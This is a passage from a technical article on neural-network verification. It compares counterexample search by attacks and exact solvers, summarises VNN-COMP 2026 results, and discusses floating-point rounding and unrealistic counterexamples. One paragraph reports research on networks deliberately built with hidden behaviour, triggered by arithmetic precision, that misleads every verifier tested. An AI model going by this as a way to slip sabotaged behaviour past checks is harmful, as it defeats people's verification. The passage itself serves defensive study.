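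The method suits true properties, because a case that contains a counterexample never gets a positive bound, however often the solver splits it, so there is no turning point to find. In the published algorithm, BMiner returns "false" only after it has fixed every ReLU on a path. The search still covers all cases, but Ren and colleagues do not prove it complete.

### Closing in on the unsafe inputs

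CORA, a tool in the 2026 competition, uses the relaxation to discard inputs that cannot be counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues describe this as repeatedly enclosing the set of unsafe inputs. CORA uses zonotopes, in which the same coefficients describe both the inputs and the outputs. It can therefore turn the condition that the output is unsafe into a condition on the inputs, and shrink the region to the inputs that meet it. The relaxation is tighter on the smaller region, so the next round can remove more inputs.

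For x from 0 to 1, the triangle relaxation of the example network allows an output of zero or less only between 0.087 and 0.893, so all other inputs in that region are safe. Repeating the calculation on the remaining interval gives the following ranges.

| Round | Inputs that may be unsafe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.087 to 0.893 |
| 2 | 0.263 to 0.848 |
| 3 | 0.523 to 0.827 |
| 4 | 0.724 to 0.817 |
| 5 | 0.79 to 0.81 |

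The last range is exactly the set of counterexamples, and the method found it without any splits. If the constant in the network is 0.4 instead of 0.2, the property is true, and the method proves this because no inputs are left after the fourth round. The method can therefore help with both true and false properties.

Shrinking doesn't always make progress. On the 20-input version, the first round removes nothing if the method keeps a separate range for each input, because whatever value one input takes, the relaxation allows the other 19 to bring the average below zero. The solver then has to split. Shrinking never removes a counterexample, so it doesn't affect whether the surrounding search is complete.

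### Why a better order doesn't speed up proofs

A solver splits a case when its bound isn't positive and its candidate counterexample is spurious. If the property is true, every candidate is spurious, so the bounds alone determine which cases are split. If the splitting rule also depends only on the current case, the solver builds the same tree regardless of the order in which it opens cases. Changing the order therefore can't reduce the number of bounds computed in a proof, although an ideal order could lead the solver directly to a counterexample when the property is false.

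Proofs get faster when bounds are tighter, quicker to compute or unnecessary. Ren and colleagues compared tools on 500 robustness problems and found that their performance differed between the two tasks. These are the totals over the five networks.

| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliva | 284 | 44 | 172 |
| α,β-CROWN | 364 | 7 | 129 |
| BMiner, exponential | 366 | 8 | 126 |
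| BMiner, gradient | 373 | 12 | 115 |

Oliva refuted six times as many properties as α,β-CROWN but proved 80 fewer. The shortfall in proofs is more likely due to Oliva's slower way of computing bounds, which uses an LP solver, than to its looking for counterexamples first. Zhang and colleagues found that choosing the next case takes almost no time compared with computing its bound.

The low number of refutations for α,β-CROWN also calls for caution, because Ren and colleagues don't say whether they switched on its opening PGD attack, which might have found some of the counterexamples that Oliva found. The choice of problems also matters. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests on one CIFAR-10 network, Oliva's greedy version settled 154 of 173 problems and α,β-CROWN settled 58. On 100 problems for a network of the same name, Ren and colleagues found α,β-CROWN slightly ahead, by 83 to 79.

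These comparisons also ran on machines with eight CPU cores, while α,β-CROWN is designed for GPUs. A GPU that bounds thousands of cases at once would process all 1,024 cases from the 20-input example in one batch, so their order would hardly matter. Ordering should still help when the tree is much larger than a batch, but the speed-ups on a GPU could be quite different. Ren and colleagues list GPU support as future work.

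ACT, another entrant in the 2026 competition, runs branch and bound in batches on CPUs or GPUs. Its search draws on eager falsification, both kinds of tree exploration and verdict boundary mining. Its competition score covers the whole tool, so it doesn't show how much each technique contributes, but ACT may provide better evidence in time.

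## How many counterexamples does each method find in practice?

In the 2026 competition, a plain gradient-based attack (PGD) found 85% as many counterexamples as the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN. Ladner and colleagues report 1,007 counterexamples for SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, and 1,182 for α,β-CROWN. PGD found all of SuperSimple's counterexamples, because the tool's one other component computes bounds and can return only unsat or unknown.

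These totals cover the regular track, which consists of the 24 benchmarks that at least half of the teams voted to include. The table shows nine of these benchmarks. NNV begins by running the network on a fixed number of sampled inputs, and SobolBox uses no gradients from the network. A blank means SobolBox did not enter.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Most found by any tool | SuperSimple | NNV | SobolBox |
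|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 47 | 38 | 47 | 42 |
| safeNLP | 30 | 662 | 662 | 645 | 203 |
| SAT ReLU | 2 to 100 | 50 | 34 | 50 | 49 |
| CORA (image classifiers) | 784 or 3,072 | 127 | 126 | 104 | |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 33 | 33 | 12 | |
| MalBeWare (malware detection) | about 4,000 | 29 | 29 | 17 | |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 39 | 35 | 10 | |
| SoundnessBench | about 12,000 | 45 | 0 | 0 | |
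| Traffic signs | 2,700 to 12,000 | 36 | 0 | 0 | |

The best results on each of the 24 benchmarks add up to 1,183 known counterexamples, one more than α,β-CROWN found by itself. More than half of these are in safeNLP, which raises SuperSimple's overall share. Outside safeNLP, SuperSimple found 345 of the 521 known counterexamples, or 66%.

Much of that shortfall is probably not due to PGD. Of the 176 known counterexamples that SuperSimple missed, 95 are in six benchmarks where it solved no instances. One of these benchmarks, which involves estimating the remaining life of aircraft parts, has 17 counterexamples. SobolBox and n2v, which also uses PGD, each found all 17, so SuperSimple's failure on that benchmark seems more likely to come from a software problem or a bad setting than from the difficulty of the search. On the benchmarks where SuperSimple solved at least one instance, it found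 1,007 of 1,088 known counterexamples (93%), or 81% if safeNLP is excluded.

These percentages are shares of the known counterexamples. On eleven of the benchmarks with counterexamples, including ACAS Xu, safeNLP and MalBeWare, α,β-CROWN decided every instance, so the number of false properties is exact. On CIFAR-100 it left 40 of 200 instances undecided, so SuperSimple's perfect score there means that it found every known counterexample, but there may be others.

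### Few inputs or large violating regions

Sampling did about as well as following gradients on ACAS Xu, whose networks have five inputs, and safeNLP, whose networks have 30. NNV found all 47 counterexamples in ACAS Xu, nine more than SuperSimple did, and 97% of those in safeNLP. Its running times suggest that it found them with its opening samples, since on ACAS Xu it typically reported a counterexample after about 7.3 seconds, while its proofs took about 18 seconds or more.

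With thousands of inputs, NNV fell far behind SuperSimple. On CIFAR-100, NNV found about a third of the known counterexamples, while SuperSimple found all of them. On TinyImageNet, NNV found about a quarter and SuperSimple found 90%.

The number of inputs is only part of the explanation. NNV found 82% of the counterexamples for the CORA networks, which take 784 or 3,072 inputs, but only 3 of 11 on the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, whose networks take at least 3,072. Some of the CORA networks had ordinary training, whereas Kaulen trained all six networks in the other benchmark to be provably robust. Such training probably leaves smaller violating regions, which random samples are less likely to hit. If a violating region fills 0.03% of the box, 10,000 random samples have a 95% chance of hitting it, whether the network takes five inputs or 5,000.

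On safeNLP, SobolBox found 203 counterexamples and NNV found 645, possibly because of the time limit. SobolBox usually found its counterexamples there in well under a second, which is consistent with their coming from its opening pass over evenly spread samples. The optimisation that follows is slower. On ACAS Xu, SobolBox took about 66 seconds to finish it and return unsat, but safeNLP allows only 20 seconds per instance. The safeNLP result is therefore closer to a test of the sampling alone than of the full method. On the other ten benchmarks it entered, SobolBox found 152 of 165 known counterexamples.

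A violating region can be tiny and still easy to reach, as in the SAT ReLU benchmark. Its networks encode logic puzzles, and a counterexample must set every input to exactly 0 or 1, so each one is a single corner of the box that a random point inside the box never hits. But the network's second output, which must fall to zero, decreases as each input moves towards the nearer of 0 and 1. Gradient descent therefore moves the inputs to a corner, and projection stops them exactly there, though the attack still has to reach a corner that solves the puzzle. n2v found all 50 counterexamples, usually in less than half a second. It completed no proofs on this benchmark, so PGD almost certainly found them. SobolBox, which has a search mode that rounds its samples to 0 or 1, found 49.

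### When gradients are missing

Only three tools found any counterexamples for the traffic-sign networks, whose sign activations give PGD no gradient to follow. α,β-CROWN found 36, Vibecheck 22 and PyRAT one.

The counterexamples may not be rare. The benchmark has 45 properties, which combine three images for each of three networks with five limits on the change per pixel (1, 3, 5, 10 or 15), and the larger limits leave a lot of room for counterexamples. Exact methods also had trouble, and no tool proved any of the properties within the limit of 480 seconds per property. The results don't show whether α,β-CROWN did better because of a good substitute for the slope, a search without gradients or its solver.

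On the benchmarks with usable gradients, the leading tools' counterexample counts usually differed by only a few. Vibecheck, for example, found the same number as α,β-CROWN on 16 of the 20 benchmarks where α,β-CROWN found any. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

### The same attack in two tools

SuperSimple and n2v both use PGD, yet their results differ by more than one might expect.

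| Benchmark | SuperSimple | n2v | Most found by any tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenging Certified Training | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| MalBeWare | 29 | 20 | 29 |
| safeNLP | 662 | 644 | 662 |
| ACAS Xu | 38 | 38 | 47 |
| SAT ReLU | 34 | 50 | 50 |
| SoundnessBench | 0 | 14 | 45 |

Neither implementation is consistently stronger. The two can differ in step sizes, restarts, choice of margin and hardware, and SuperSimple ran on a machine without a GPU. Any count reported for "PGD" therefore applies to one implementation with one set of settings.

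The ACAS Xu results hint at how much the settings matter. Both tools missed nine counterexamples, but α,β-CROWN took only 0.3 to 0.5 seconds to find some of the ones that SuperSimple missed. That leaves hardly any time for branch and bound, so its opening attack very probably found them. α,β-CROWN's competition settings for these networks include 10,000 restarts.

SuperSimple may have stopped its attack too early, since the attack was apparently still finding counterexamples when it reached its time limit. It found some counterexamples on ACAS Xu only after about six seconds, and its fastest proofs, which can begin only after the attack has failed, took about 6.5 seconds.

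### How the benchmarks were chosen

Several benchmark designers ran an attack before the competition and used the result to select instances, so the counts partly reflect their choices.

The ml4acopf benchmark uses networks that predict how to run a power grid. Its designers adjusted the size of the input changes and the allowed error by testing whether simple PGD could easily find a counterexample, and they describe the result as robust against that attack. SuperSimple found none of the six known counterexamples, n2v, NNV and SobolBox each found three, and three stronger tools found all six. Because the designers picked problems on which simple PGD fails, these results don't show that PGD is useless on power-grid networks in general.

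The vision transformer benchmark leaves out images for which PGD could find a counterexample, and no tool found one for any of the remaining 200. α,β-CROWN proved that 123 of these have no counterexample, so at most 77 can have one.

The choice of images can also favour an attack. The same designers made the CIFAR-100 benchmark, removing images that a basic bound could prove robust and keeping a small share, around 18%, with known adversarial examples. If they identified those examples with an attack, PGD's success in finding them again is unsurprising.

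### How α,β-CROWN found 45 hidden counterexamples

The gap between SuperSimple and the leading tools was widest on SoundnessBench, the benchmark with counterexamples planted where attacks can't easily find them. The competition's version has two networks with 1.7 million parameters and about 12,000 inputs, while the largest networks in the original version by Zhou and colleagues have 75 inputs.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) states that every instance in the 2025 version of the benchmark was false, so any unsat answer was probably a bug. The 2026 version mixes true and false properties, and several tools each proved 14 of its 60 instances.

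| Tool | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 45 |
| Vibecheck | 39 |
| n2v | 14 |
| NeuralSAT | 13 |
| PyRAT | 7 |
| SuperSimple | 0 |
| CORA | 0 |

The competition results don't show which component of α,β-CROWN found its 45 counterexamples, but the running times give some clues. On the first 29 instances, all its proofs took less than a second, while each of its 22 counterexamples took at least 20 seconds. A long attack can't have run first, because it would have delayed the proofs too, so α,β-CROWN must have tried a quick proof early on and started the long search only when that failed.

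The 22 times also fall into groups. Twelve are between 20 and 21 seconds, seven are between 27 and 29, and the other three are at about 35, 42 and 113 seconds. Up to 42 seconds, the groups are roughly seven seconds apart, which suggests that the search runs in rounds of fixed length, such as batches of restarts. Rounds of branch and bound could produce the same spacing, so it is at best weak evidence of restarts.

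Vibecheck found 19 of those 22 counterexamples, all but one of them faster than α,β-CROWN. The three it missed were the ones α,β-CROWN took longest to find. So some planted counterexamples seem to be harder to find than others, even for quite different tools.

α,β-CROWN's result comes with an obvious caveat, since its developers also proposed the benchmark and may have known better than anyone how to search it. Vibecheck's developers had no such advantage. n2v's 14 counterexamples show something else. It completed no proofs on this benchmark, so they probably came from PGD, the very attack that the benchmark's designers set out to defeat. Zhou and colleagues expected the hiding places to wear out. They recommend retesting the planted counterexamples whenever a verifier adopts a new attack.

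### Attack or solver?

The largest problem with all these comparisons is that complete tools run attacks too. α,β-CROWN's total of 1,182 includes any counterexamples that its opening PGD attack found, that its later attacks found inside smaller cases, or that its bounds led to. The competition scores each tool as a whole and has no runs with the attack or the solver switched off, which would directly measure what each contributes.

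Taking the better result of SuperSimple and n2v on each benchmark gives 1,080 of the 1,183 known counterexamples, or 91%. This is a rough estimate of the share that PGD finds, and it could be slightly too high because n2v also has an exact method.

Of the 103 that remain, 36 are in the traffic-sign networks, where ordinary gradients are useless, and 31 are in SoundnessBench, whose designers hid them deliberately. The other 36 are spread over seven benchmarks and include the nine from ACAS Xu that more restarts would probably find. For networks with usable gradients and no deliberately hidden counterexamples, exact search seems to have been necessary for only a few percent of the counterexamples that anyone found.

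Running times help show whether the attack or the solver found a particular counterexample. NeuralSAT found most of its ACAS Xu counterexamples in under 0.6 seconds but needed about 17 seconds for two, longer than for most of its proofs. Those two most likely came from its solver, after its attack had failed.

When a solver finds a counterexample, a stronger attack might have found one too. On safeNLP, many of NeuralSAT's counterexamples took two to four seconds, about as long as its proofs, so its solver may have found them. SuperSimple refuted the same properties with PGD, usually in less than 0.2 seconds and without a GPU. If NeuralSAT's solver did find them, it was needed only because NeuralSAT's attack was weak.

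The time needed to find a counterexample also depends heavily on how well it is hidden. These are typical times for α,β-CROWN, excluding startup time.

| Benchmark | To find a counterexample | To complete a proof |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 0.3 seconds | 0.3 to 2.5 seconds |
| SAT ReLU | 0.2 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| safeNLP | 0.3 to 0.7 seconds | 0.1 to 1.6 seconds |
| SoundnessBench | 20 to 30 seconds | under 1 second |

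On the first two benchmarks, refuting a property is quicker than proving one, as we would expect if an attack finds a counterexample immediately. On safeNLP, the two take about the same time. On SoundnessBench, proving is quicker, because a quick bound is enough to prove the true properties, while refuting the false ones takes a long search.

### Robot controllers with known answers

The mixed-integer study of two robust MNIST networks, described earlier, was a controlled comparison because it ran an attack and an exact solver separately on the same problems.

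Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) ran a larger comparison on much smaller networks in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*. They trained 780 controllers for a wheeled robot that has to reach a target without a map. Each controller has nine inputs: seven distance readings, the angle to the target and the distance to it. It has two hidden layers of 16 ReLUs and three outputs, which are scores for moving forward, turning left and turning right. All 780 reached the target in at least 96% of attempts during training.

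The comparison used three properties, one each for an obstacle straight ahead, slightly to the left and slightly to the right. In each case the robot is too close to the obstacle to move forward safely but has room to turn. The controller violates the property if "forward" gets the highest score. To exclude near-ties, Amir and colleagues required "forward" to win by a set amount for both the attack and the solver. This amount was larger than the winning margin in three quarters of the controllers' ordinary decisions.

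The solver, Marabou, decided all 2,340 combinations of controller and property and found that the property failed in 2,126. The attack found counterexamples for 1,421 of those, or 67%. The attack's success depended strongly on which of three reinforcement learning algorithms was used to train the controller.

| Training algorithm | Properties checked | False according to Marabou | Refuted by the attack | Share found |
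|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 780 | 765 | 405 | 53% |
| Reinforce | 780 | 761 | 671 | 88% |
| PPO | 780 | 600 | 345 | 58% |
| All | 2,340 | 2,126 | 1,421 | 67% |

The uneven success rates would mislead anyone choosing between the algorithms. The attack found 405 violations in controllers trained with DDQN and 671 in those trained with Reinforce, which makes DDQN look much safer, but Marabou's results show that the two are almost equally unsafe. The attack also made DDQN look nearly as safe as PPO, which was the safest of the three by a wide margin.

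Most of the attack's failures were misses. It found nothing in 919 cases, and only 214 of those properties were true.

#### Would restarts have closed the gap?

The attack was the basic iterative method (I-FGSM), which took 40 signed steps of 0.01 from a single starting point, the centre of the region. By 2022, PGD with random starts had been standard for several years and AutoAttack had been available for two, so "state-of-the-art", as Amir and colleagues describe the gradient attacks they compare against, is too strong.

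With a single start, the result of a gradient-based attack depends on which basin of attraction the start falls in. If each random start had a two-thirds chance of success on every false property, five starts would find counterexamples to more than 99% of those properties. This calculation is optimistic because the chance of success must differ between properties, and nearly every start may fail on some of them.

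The short run also limited the attack, because 40 steps of 0.01 can move an input by at most 0.4. The angle to the target ranges from 0 to 1, so an attack that starts at 0.5 cannot test an angle below 0.1 or above 0.9. Seven of the other inputs range from 0.2 to 1, and reaching either end from the centre takes all 40 steps in the same direction. The lowest margin of a piecewise linear network often lies at a corner of the region, and this attack could get close to most corners only at the end of its run, if at all. Random starts would reduce this problem too, since some begin near the edges.

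An efficient attack could have tried tens of thousands of starting points in the few seconds that Marabou usually needed for each of these properties. The networks have only 448 weights, not counting biases, so a 40-step run from one starting point takes about 36,000 multiplications. At a billion multiplications per second, that is more than 25,000 runs per second.

I-FGSM's failure on a third of the false properties is therefore weak evidence about what a well-run attack would miss. The ACAS Xu results suggest that such an attack would miss far fewer, since those networks are larger and α,β-CROWN's attack seems to have found even the counterexamples that SuperSimple missed. How many it would still miss is unknown, because the comparison did not include an attack with restarts.

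The 67% leaves out the searches Amir and colleagues ran with Marabou for endless loops, in which the robot turns on the spot and never moves forward. Marabou found 619 controllers that can alternate between right and left turns forever, usually within minutes. Loops of 12 turns in one direction were much harder to find. Marabou found 293 of them, but these searches usually took hours. Of all the queries in the study, 9.6% reached the 12-hour limit, and all of those were about 12-turn loops. Amir and colleagues did not run the attack on any of the loop properties because they considered it unsuitable for properties that span several time steps. They could have used an attack that searches only over the free sensor readings, and it could have saved the most time on the 12-turn loops, where Marabou was slowest.

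## Is a reported counterexample real?

Checking a reported counterexample takes only one run of the network, but the result can depend on how the computer does the arithmetic. Solvers treat a network as a function of real numbers, while a deployed network rounds after almost every operation. When the margin is close to zero, rounding can change its sign.

### A margin that changes sign

For the example network f(x) = 0.2 + x − 11·ReLU(x − 0.7) + 20·ReLU(x − 0.8), the counterexamples are the inputs from 0.79 to 0.81. Suppose a tool reports 0.81, where the output is exactly zero. Most machine learning software stores numbers in 32 bits, and the nearest 32-bit number to 0.81 is about 0.8100000024. That number is just outside the interval, so the exact output there is positive.

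The network's own numbers change too. In 32 bits, 0.7 becomes about 0.699999988 and 0.8 becomes about 0.800000012, and the output weights −11 and 20 magnify these errors.

| Arithmetic | Output at 0.8100000024 |
|---|---|
| Exact | 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 64-bit | 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 32-bit, adding the terms from left to right | −3.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 32-bit, adding the constant 0.2 last | −3.4 × 10⁻⁷ |

The input is therefore a counterexample for the 32-bit network but not for the network that a solver analyses.

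The last two rows differ because the result of a rounded sum depends on the order of its terms. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives a more extreme example. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 needs one more binary digit than the format has and rounds back to 2²⁴. In 64-bit arithmetic, the sum is 1. If a margin is this sum minus 0.5, it is −0.5 in 32 bits and 0.5 in 64 bits. Subtracting the two large terms first gives a margin of 0.5 in both.

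Users rarely control the order of arithmetic operations. It depends on the hardware, the software library and how the work is split between processors, and it can change between runs on parallel hardware. Szász and colleagues therefore treat a deployed network's output as a set of possible values. By their definition, the network satisfies the property only if every value in the set does.

Solvers also introduce errors, because they accept solutions that violate constraints by a tiny amount. In a mixed-integer program, a neuron's output y must satisfy y ≤ u·δ, where u is an upper bound on the output and δ = 0 when the neuron is off. If the solver accepts δ = 10⁻⁵ as zero and u is 100, the neuron can output 0.001 while counting as off. The solver may then report an input that is not a counterexample for the actual network.

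Rounding is most likely to invalidate counterexamples on the edge of the violating region. On the example network, Reluplex stopped at x = 0.79, where the output is exactly zero, because it only needed to satisfy the constraints. A solver that minimises the margin would return 0.8, where the output is −0.1 and rounding makes no practical difference. A tool can also take a few gradient steps from a borderline counterexample to lower its margin before reporting it.

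### How the 2026 competition checks counterexamples

Earlier editions of VNN-COMP allowed a counterexample to violate the property's constraints by up to a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the problem, since a true property can become false when its region is slightly enlarged. One tool could then prove the original property while another refuted the relaxed one, and both answers would count as correct.

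Suppose the input region for the example network is only 0 to 0.7899. The lowest output there is 0.001, so the property is true. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on the input, a tool could submit 0.79, where the output is zero, as a counterexample.

The 2026 rules require the input to satisfy the original constraints exactly. The organisers ignore any output the tool reports and recompute the output with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks.

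| Input | Recomputed output | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| inside the region | violates the property | correct, and overrules another tool's "unsat" |
| inside the region | within 10⁻⁴ of a violation | no penalty, but cannot overrule an "unsat" |
| inside the region | further from a violation | incorrect, 150 points deducted |
| outside the region | any | incorrect, 150 points deducted |

If the example network's constant is 0.30005, its lowest output is 0.00005 and the property is true. Neither a tool that reports x = 0.8 as a counterexample nor a tool that proves the property is penalized. The two answers still contradict each other, but the near miss can no longer make the other tool lose points. Ladner and colleagues don't make clear whether the near miss earns points. They write both that only exact violations received the regular score for a sat answer and that near misses received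 full points.

A strict requirement that inputs lie inside the allowed region can reject a counterexample even when the attack has found a genuine weakness. Projection often puts an input exactly on a bound. If the upper bound is 0.81, rounding to the nearest 32-bit floating-point number moves the input to 0.8100000024, which is outside the region. The tool should round towards the inside instead.

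The output tolerance also has a weakness, because it is fixed at 10⁻⁴ regardless of the scale of the scores. Dividing all of a classifier's scores by 1,000 changes no label, but it reduces a miss of 0.05, which is outside the tolerance, to 0.00005, which is within it.

Even the fixed reference run computes only one rounded version of the network. The organisers ran it on the processor of the machine type each team had chosen, so two teams' counterexamples may have been checked on different hardware. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still change category, and that the rule cannot define validity independently of an implementation.

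### Which wrong answers were invalid counterexamples?

The organisers penalised 1,135 answers in the regular track, 955 of them from Agate. The published counts combine invalid counterexamples, missing counterexamples and false proofs. A tool penalised on a true property must have reported a violation without a valid counterexample, but a tool penalised on a false property may have submitted an invalid counterexample or claimed a proof.

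| Tool | Penalties | Benchmarks | What the results establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, including 661 in safeNLP | at least 14 invalid counterexamples, probably nearly all |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP 86, SoundnessBench 8 | mostly on false properties, type unknown |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP 54, three others 4 | type unknown |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU | type unknown |
| ACT | 10 | distribution shift 7, ACAS Xu 3 | the three on ACAS Xu were invalid counterexamples |
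| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN | probably false claims of "unsat" |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench | type unknown |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU | on a false property, type unknown |

David Shriver attributes Agate's poor result partly to the late bug that corrupted its counterexamples, and the counts support this. Agate received no credit for any counterexample, and on several benchmarks it received exactly as many penalties as there were false properties, such as 17 of 17 for the aircraft-parts networks. On safeNLP it received 661 penalties for 662 false properties. Its attack probably worked well, and the bug then corrupted the counterexamples it found.

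The bug doesn't explain all of Agate's penalties. On three benchmarks, Agate had so many penalties that at least 14 must be for properties that α,β-CROWN proved true. These properties have no counterexamples for the bug to corrupt, so Agate must have made another error, perhaps in how it read the properties or evaluated the networks.

NeuralSAT's case is harder to settle. On safeNLP it correctly proved 390 of the 418 true properties, so at most 28 of its 86 penalties there concern true properties and at least 58 concern false ones. Invalid counterexamples are a plausible cause, because the 2026 report and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* list the same version of NeuralSAT's code, so the stricter input rule applied to a tool written before the rule existed. On SoundnessBench, false proofs are just as plausible, since Zhou and colleagues designed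 the original benchmark to expose them.

The distinction matters to anyone who uses these tools, because one run of the network exposes an invalid counterexample but not a false proof.

The scoring treats both the same. If NeuralSAT had answered "unknown" in those 94 cases, it would have gained about 140 points in the overall ranking and finished third instead of fourth, ahead of PyRAT.

All of SuperSimple's penalties were on SAT ReLU. Every counterexample there has a margin of exactly zero because neither output can go past its required value. A small inaccuracy could therefore invalidate a counterexample or, less likely, make a lower bound look positive.

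### Real counterexamples that a proof misses

Rounding can also give a deployed network counterexamples that its real-number version does not have. Suppose the example network's constant is 0.3000001. Its lowest output is 10⁻⁷, at x = 0.8, so the property is true and an exact solver correctly returns unsat. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding the terms from left to right gives −1.2 × 10⁻⁷ at that input. If the competition's reference run adds them in the same order, the input is a valid counterexample, and a tool that returned unsat loses 150 points even though its answer is correct for the real-number network.

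In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) developed efficient ways to find inputs that prove a verifier unsound, and found such inputs for two verifiers.

Szász and colleagues point out that this method works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precision, and they extend the problem to differences in the order of operations. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the real-number network, and practically sound if they hold for the network as deployed. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic does not make it practically sound, because it would only analyse the real-number network more accurately.

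A careful verifier that uses interval arithmetic rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so its interval always contains the exact sum. But it computes the interval using only one order of operations. Szász and colleagues prove that the interval also contains the rounded result if that order produces the most extreme value. A sum of many terms can be arranged in a huge number of ways, and the one that produces the most extreme value is generally unknown.

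An attacker can exploit rounding to mislead a verifier. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1 in exact arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. If a network behaves well when this sum is 1 and changes its labels when it is 0, a verifier may prove that the network behaves well even though users get the changed labels. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour triggered by the precision or order of operations, and misled every verifier they tested. Because these networks were sabotaged, the result doesn't show how often rounding invalidates a proof about an ordinary network.

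In an ordinary network, rounding is most likely to invalidate a proof when the proved margin is tiny. If the lower bound on the margin is 0.1 and rounding can change the output by at most 10⁻⁵, the proof still holds for the deployed network. But it is hard to find a trustworthy limit on the rounding error. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point, as a possible way to get one. PyRAT's developers claim that their tool is sound under floating-point arithmetic, but the 2026 description restricts this claim to CPUs, and PyRAT ran on a machine with a GPU that year.

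Attacks have an advantage here because they can run the deployed network itself. Any counterexample they find this way is real for that program on that machine, even if exact arithmetic would give a different result. If the order of operations varies between runs, the check is worth repeating several times.

### Can a tool verify the program itself?

A solver could in principle analyse the code that runs the network, including every rounding step. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 C programs for which the right answer was known. The programs ranged from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters.

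One of their examples is the SoftSign activation, x / (|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic it never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic it does:

| x | Computed SoftSign |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.9375 |
| 15.00000286 | 0.93749994 |

The fault comes from rounding in the denominator. The spacing between 32-bit floating-point numbers doubles at 16, so adding 1 to the second input rounds the denominator up to about 16.0000038 and makes the quotient slightly too small. A solver that uses real numbers would prove that SoftSign is monotonic and never find this pair.

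On average, the verifiers gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong answer for 3%, and did not decide the rest, so roughly one in five of their definite answers was wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Functions such as tanh are harder to handle because their exact results depend on the maths library, but giving the verifiers explicit code for these functions barely helped.

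Software verifiers have improved in response to better benchmarks. Most improved greatly between 2023 and 2024, after an earlier version of the benchmark came out, though the newer version has had a more moderate effect so far. For now, software verifiers are useful for checking small components, while checking whole networks still depends on real-number solvers and testing.

### Counterexamples that never occur in use

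A counterexample can pass every numerical check and still be irrelevant. Afzal, Gupta and Akshay (2025) call a counterexample a false positive if it breaks the written property but an expert in the field would not consider it genuine. They argue that researchers concentrate on finding counterexamples or proving that none exist, and often neglect whether the counterexamples are genuine.

When a reported counterexample isn't real, the usual cause is an input region that includes more than the situations it is meant to represent. For instance, the competition's MetaRoom benchmark checks whether a classifier still recognises an object when a camera moves or turns very slightly. Its designers bounded each pixel by its lowest and highest values during the movement. The resulting box contains every image the camera would take, but also images that combine one pixel from the start of the movement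 with another from the end. A counterexample of that kind may not correspond to any camera position.

The safeNLP benchmark has the same problem with text. A counterexample is a list of 30 numbers within a box of embeddings, and it may not be the embedding of any sentence.

If the box contains every realistic input, a proof for the box covers them all. But a counterexample shows only that the property fails somewhere in the box, and the property may still hold for every realistic input.

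#### Searching over generated inputs

One way to exclude unrealistic inputs is to search over the inputs to a generative model, such as the angle of a drawn digit. The generator turns these into an image for the network under test. Three of the competition's benchmarks work this way.

- **cGAN**: the generator draws the road scene from a requested distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and a second network's estimate of the distance must stay close to the requested one.
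- **Distribution shift**: the generator draws slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and a classifier must still recognise it.
- **LinearizeNN**: the generator draws the view from a taxiing aircraft, given its position, its heading and two numbers for the surroundings. The output of the steering network must stay close to that of a simple linear model.

An attack needs little change to search over a generator's inputs. Backpropagation runs through both the generator and the network being tested, and projection only has to keep the inputs within their allowed range. A solver has to relax the generator's layers as well, which loosens its bounds, but it can split on the generator's few inputs instead of on thousands of pixels.

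The number of counterexamples found depended more on the benchmark than on the type of search.

| Tool | cGAN | Distribution shift | LinearizeNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known counterexamples | 12 | 8 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 12 | 8 | 1 |
| NNV (samples first) | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| SobolBox (no gradients) | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| n2v (PGD) | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| SuperSimple (PGD) | 0 | 8 | 1 |

NNV and SobolBox did well, as we would expect with so few inputs to vary. On cGAN, both found more counterexamples than n2v, but a fault in n2v could explain this just as well as a weakness in PGD could. SuperSimple found no counterexamples on cGAN, but this is probably little evidence about PGD, because SuperSimple solved no cGAN instances of any kind.

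The tools differed more in how many properties they proved. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each proved eight cGAN properties and NeuralSAT proved four, while NNV, n2v and CORA proved none. α,β-CROWN found most of its cGAN counterexamples in about half a second, but its proofs took from several seconds to about two minutes. On distribution shift, six of the tools decided all 72 properties.

The evidence is limited because only 21 counterexamples are known. None of the three benchmarks has a version where the pixels vary freely, so we can't tell how much the generator helped or hindered each kind of search.

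A generator also introduces its own errors. If the distance estimate in cGAN is wrong, the error may come from the second network, or the generator may have drawn the vehicle at the wrong distance. Someone has to look at the image to find out which. A proof covers only the images that the generator can draw.

The generator may also produce an image that no camera would capture. In cGAN, the second network outputs a score for how real the image looks, but the property does not use it. Requiring a minimum score would exclude images that this network classifies as fake. The new margin would be the larger of the old margin and the minimum score minus the image's score.

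## What does it show when no counterexample is found?

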